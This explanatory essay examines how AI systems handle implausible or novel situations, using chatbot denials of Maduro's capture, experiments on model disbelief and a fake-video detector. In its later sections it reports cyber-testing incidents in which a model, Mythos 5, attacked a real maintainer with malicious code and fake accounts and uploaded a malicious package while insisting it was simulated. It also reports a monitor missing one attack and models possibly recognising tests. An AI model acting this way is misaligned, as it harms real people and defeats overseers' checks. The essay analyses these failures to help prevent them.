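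Almost every situation is new in some detail, so an agent that avoided everything new would be useless. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study in which planning for the worst case did more harm than good. Partly for this reason, their agent ignores the least probable models. But if its list of models is long enough to keep the risk of an unwanted event happening for the first time below 1%, the agent might still do very little without its mentor.

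One answer is that an agent can reasonably take more risks when it can undo its mistakes. Suppose a delivery robot earns £8 a trip on its usual route and has 1,000 trips left. An untried route might earn £9 a trip, or £1,000 more in total, but the robot might also get stuck there and cost £100 to rescue. If it can go back to its usual route afterwards, a failed attempt costs £108, including the lost trip, and trying is worthwhile unless the chance of failure is above 90%. If getting stuck would destroy the robot, failure costs £8,100, including the lost earnings from all 1,000 trips, and trying is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 11%.

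However, the robot has to know which mistakes it can undo, and it may have no experience of that either. Sending it a few metres along the new route and back would be a sensible first step, unless the floor might give way.

Gathering information can also help people who disagree about the prior. Suppose the pharmacist with the £1 tests is about to supply the drug to 1,000 more patients on one day and must decide beforehand whether to test them all. A specialist could say for certain whether the drug can cause the reaction. Under the Beta(0.1, 1) prior, the pharmacist would otherwise spend £1,000 on tests, and there is a 70% chance that the specialist would show them to be unnecessary, so the answer is worth about £700. Under the uniform prior, the pharmacist would otherwise skip the tests. There is only a 1 in 3,002 chance that the answer would change that decision, but the change would prevent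 an expected £66,000 of harm, so the answer is worth about £22. If the specialist charges £20, the pharmacist should ask under either prior.

When a robot cannot tell whether a situation is impossible or just rare, it would make more sense to ask a human only if a mistake could be serious enough to justify the operator's time. A home robot that finds an unfamiliar mug can pick it up carefully, but if it finds an unlabelled bottle in the medicine cabinet, it should ask before giving any to a patient. Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, propose that a robot should stop or hand control to a human operator when it detects a situation that its training did not cover. They also point out that most situations are individually rare but together make up a large share of what a robot meets, so a robot that handed over every time would need an operator almost constantly.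 Stopping is not always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil.

People who answer such requests can make mistakes too. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches an agent may not recognise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out alone. In their design, the mentor therefore chooses the action instead of approving the agent's plan. This takes more of the mentor's time, but the mentor doesn't have to spot the flaw in a plan that no person would have made.

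## What should an AI do when a situation seems too strange to be real?

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that no credible reporting supported the claim and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, first said it had no information about such an event, then searched the web and corrected itself. Google's chatbot also answered correctly.

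### Why a chatbot might deny the news

A model's training data stop at a date called the cutoff. For the version of ChatGPT that Wired used, this was September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The cutoff explains why the model had no record of the January 2026 raid, but it doesn't justify denying that the raid happened. Text from 2024 would not report the raid whether or not it took place, so the missing record was not evidence either way.

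When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question, and an automated system determines when they do. CJR therefore blames the wrong answer on a failure to search. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, reports that OpenAI had apparently fixed this particular problem within hours, so the later answer may have resulted from that fix. Either way, a model with old training data could answer correctly once it searched.

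It is harder to tell whether the chatbots also rejected the news because it sounded implausible. ChatGPT's reply attributed the user's supposed confusion to causes such as "sensational headlines", but it may have produced this explanation only to support a denial it had already written. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. The question's wording, rather than the event, may have triggered the flag. But a system should check a suspicious claim more carefully than usual, and this one apparently checked less.

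The US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro was surprising, but it had a precedent in Panama, whose ruler, Manuel Noriega, surrendered to invading US forces on 3 January 1990. Suppose a chatbot puts the chance that US forces have captured Maduro since its training cutoff at 1 in 1,000, and that people are 500 times as likely to ask about his capture if it happened than if it didn't. A question about his capture then raises the probability to about 33%, which is high enough to justify a search that takes a few seconds.

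### Mistakes about facts that a model doubts

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether disbelief causes errors more generally. They collected facts about Czech and Slovak life and made two false versions of each, one with details swapped in from other facts and one with invented details. They asked nine models to turn all three versions into ordinary sentences without changing the content, which produced 32,832 matched sets of three outputs. Another model, Kimi K3, scored each output's faithfulness from 1 to 5. In a separate task, the nine models judged whether each version was true, altered or invented.

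| Size of model | Facts that were true | Facts that were altered | Facts the model judged true | Facts the model judged altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (two models) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.94 | 4.92 |
| Medium (four models) | 4.78 | 4.73 | 4.72 | 4.80 |
| Small (three models) | 3.80 | 3.73 | 3.88 | 3.44 |

Across all the models, altering the facts lowered the score by only 0.05 points, and even this difference may come from the scoring. On a sample that people also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true facts but only 0.16 for altered ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the scorer, the drop was 0.18 points, though its scores agreed less well with the human ones.

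The last two columns are more relevant, because a model can't disbelieve a false statement it judges true. The small models scored 0.44 points lower on facts they judged altered than on facts they judged true. But the most faithful of the three judged 94% of the facts true, which raises the average for that category and probably accounts for about a quarter of the gap. A similar effect can explain why the medium models seem to do better on facts they judged altered, since the least faithful of the four judged 92% of the facts true.

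No model sorted more than 54% of the facts correctly, and guessing would give about 33%, so the models may not have held strong beliefs about many of them. The task was to repeat the data provided, and the clearest errors came when a model knew the real facts. When given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date. It also rejected 1848 as the year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he hadn't been born yet.

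Disbelief can do more damage when a system's job is to decide what is true. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector built from two copies of GPT-4o. One copy looks for signs of fakery in the video, the other searches the web, and a small network combines their verdicts. The detector classified about 86% of videos correctly. One video it wrongly classified as fake was about a real construction accident in which a steel bar impaled someone. The first copy described the accident as "highly improbable", and the second found no reports of it and concluded that it was fabricated.

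Luo and colleagues note that local news outlets might have described the accident in different words, or that the search might have excluded the relevant pages because of their dates. Their published counts show that the searching copy's verdicts were generally weak evidence. Across two sets of videos, it called 75% of the fake ones fake, but also 45% of the real ones, so a verdict of "fake" should multiply the odds that a video is fake by only about 1.7. The combining network overruled 155 of the searching copy's 196 wrong verdicts on real videos. When the first copy had made the same mistake, the network overruled a slightly smaller share, 46 of 64. The construction accident was one of the shared mistakes it did not overrule. In another, the first copy rejected a real video partly on the grounds that 29 February 2024 did not exist.

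### When a model suspects a test

A model can also doubt its whole situation and conclude that it is in a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas".

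In August, AISI was not yet sure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted the task just before the attack, using a program that imitated the internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

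After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Of the other six models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

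Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model inferred that an AI agent must be running the project. But a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it was not evidence for either explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid reasons only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to carry on.

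They also tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Most of the models questioned in more than half of their runs whether the websites they reached were real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. These suspicions were correct because the program had made up the results, but the same suspicion had been wrong in July.

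Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse, depending on what it thinks the test is for. If it thinks its targets are simulated, it may attack because nobody would get hurt. If it thinks someone is testing its ethics, it may hold back. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an ethics test in only 2% of its runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 60%. Newer Anthropic models mentioned this possibility much more often and tried to deliver such code in at most 1%. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests.

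### Being told that nothing is real

In four other incidents, which Anthropic analysed in September 2026, testers told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept saying that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to conclude that the same evidence came from a real system when Anthropic showed it to them one piece at a time, without the rest of the task.

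Here too, making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model did better at first. It spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was looking at a replica of the whole internet, but it stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran the task from earlier points, the model usually carried on attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck.

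Telling a model that a situation is real helps only if testers don't also say so in simulations. The edited summaries in AISI's replays described a real maintainer, but the replays could not affect anyone. Testers need such replays to study a model safely, but a model that learned how they worked would have reason to ignore the same statement when it was true.

### How suspicious should a model be?

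In its constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the model should think and act, Anthropic asks Claude to be careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real. This caution makes sense even for a model that is usually right about simulations. If it attacks whenever it is 99% sure its target is simulated, and that confidence is justified, about one attack in a hundred will hit a real person.

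When Anthropic announced the constitution, it said that strict rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, and that it uses them only for some especially dangerous kinds of behaviour. The advice on unreal situations therefore leaves much to Claude's judgement, and that judgement failed in the July incident. A rule against attacking anyone outside the exercise would have been easier to apply. The model would not have had to decide whether the maintainer was real, because the attack was outside the task either way.

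On the other hand, a model that treats every strange claim as true would be easy to deceive. Maduro's capture was real, but EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that widely shared pictures of guards leading him across an airfield were fake. It used a tool that detects hidden marks left by Google's image generators. PolitiFact found fake clips of people celebrating, in which objects vanished and flags had the wrong design. If a chatbot had responded to its mistake about the raid by believing every claim about it, it would have vouched for these fakes too.

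Fraudsters also rely on strange stories. Suppose an assistant that manages a company's payments gets an email saying the director has been arrested abroad and needs £50,000 for bail within the hour. This could be true, but an assistant that considered only what would happen if the story were true would send the money. It also has to consider what would happen if the story were false. The constitution's advice is most useful when a model is about to do something harmful because it thinks the harm isn't real.

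### Acting acceptably either way

A model can often avoid both errors by saying it is unsure, checking, and meanwhile choosing an action that would be acceptable whether or not the claim is true. A pessimistic agent similarly plans for the worst plausible case.

| Situation | Risky if the claim is false | Risky if the claim is true | Acceptable either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks about a president's capture | Explain why it happened | Deny that it happened | Give the date of the cutoff and search |
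| An email says the director needs bail | Send the money | Delete the email | Phone the director's office on a known number |
| A hacking exercise leads to someone who may be real | Abandon the exercise | Attack them | Leave them alone and ask the organisers |

(In the last row, the claim is that the person is real. If it is false, abandoning the exercise only wastes some work.)

Claude came close to this in its answer about Maduro. It first reported what it knew, which would have been reasonable even if the story had been false, and then it searched. ChatGPT could have done the same even without a better sense of what was plausible.

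Mythos 5 sometimes used a superficially similar argument in the incident Anthropic analysed. When it saw signs that it was on the real internet, it reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. This addressed whether the step would succeed, when the model should have considered whether it would be acceptable.

The person or program that checks should preferably have no stake in the answer. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better than the copy doing the task, so a developer could have a fresh copy review the evidence before the model does anything drastic. The fresh copy should not see the first copy's reasoning, because one of Anthropic's monitoring programs read that reasoning, accepted that the environment was simulated, and would have missed the attack. Two copies can still share a mistake, as the video detector's copies did, so a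 search that finds nothing should not count as confirmation that nothing happened.

### When checking is impossible

A chatbot can't always look up a claim. It may have no web access, the event may be too recent or local for anyone to have published anything about it, or the matter may be private. If a user writes that her brother has just confessed to a crime, no search will confirm it, but the chatbot can still tell her how to find a lawyer. It can say that its advice depends on her account without accusing her of making it up.

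A model also can't check its situation if every test passes through the system in question. If a simulation returns exactly what the real internet would, the results are equally likely either way, so they don't change the odds. The model could look for flaws, but finding none might only mean the simulation is good. It would need a source outside the system, such as a person it can contact by a separate route, and even that person could be part of the test. A developer can make a wrong guess less dangerous. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

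Sometimes, also, no action is acceptable both if the situation is real and if it isn't. Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam, and a sensor reports that the water has risen three metres in a minute. Leaving the gates shut could destroy the dam if the reading is right, but opening them would flood a campsite downstream for no reason if it is wrong. The system can't wait for an engineer to drive out, so it has to compare the probabilities of a sensor fault and a sudden flood, and it may never have recorded either. A second sensor, installed beforehand with its own power supply and connection, would help much more than better reasoning about the first one's reading.
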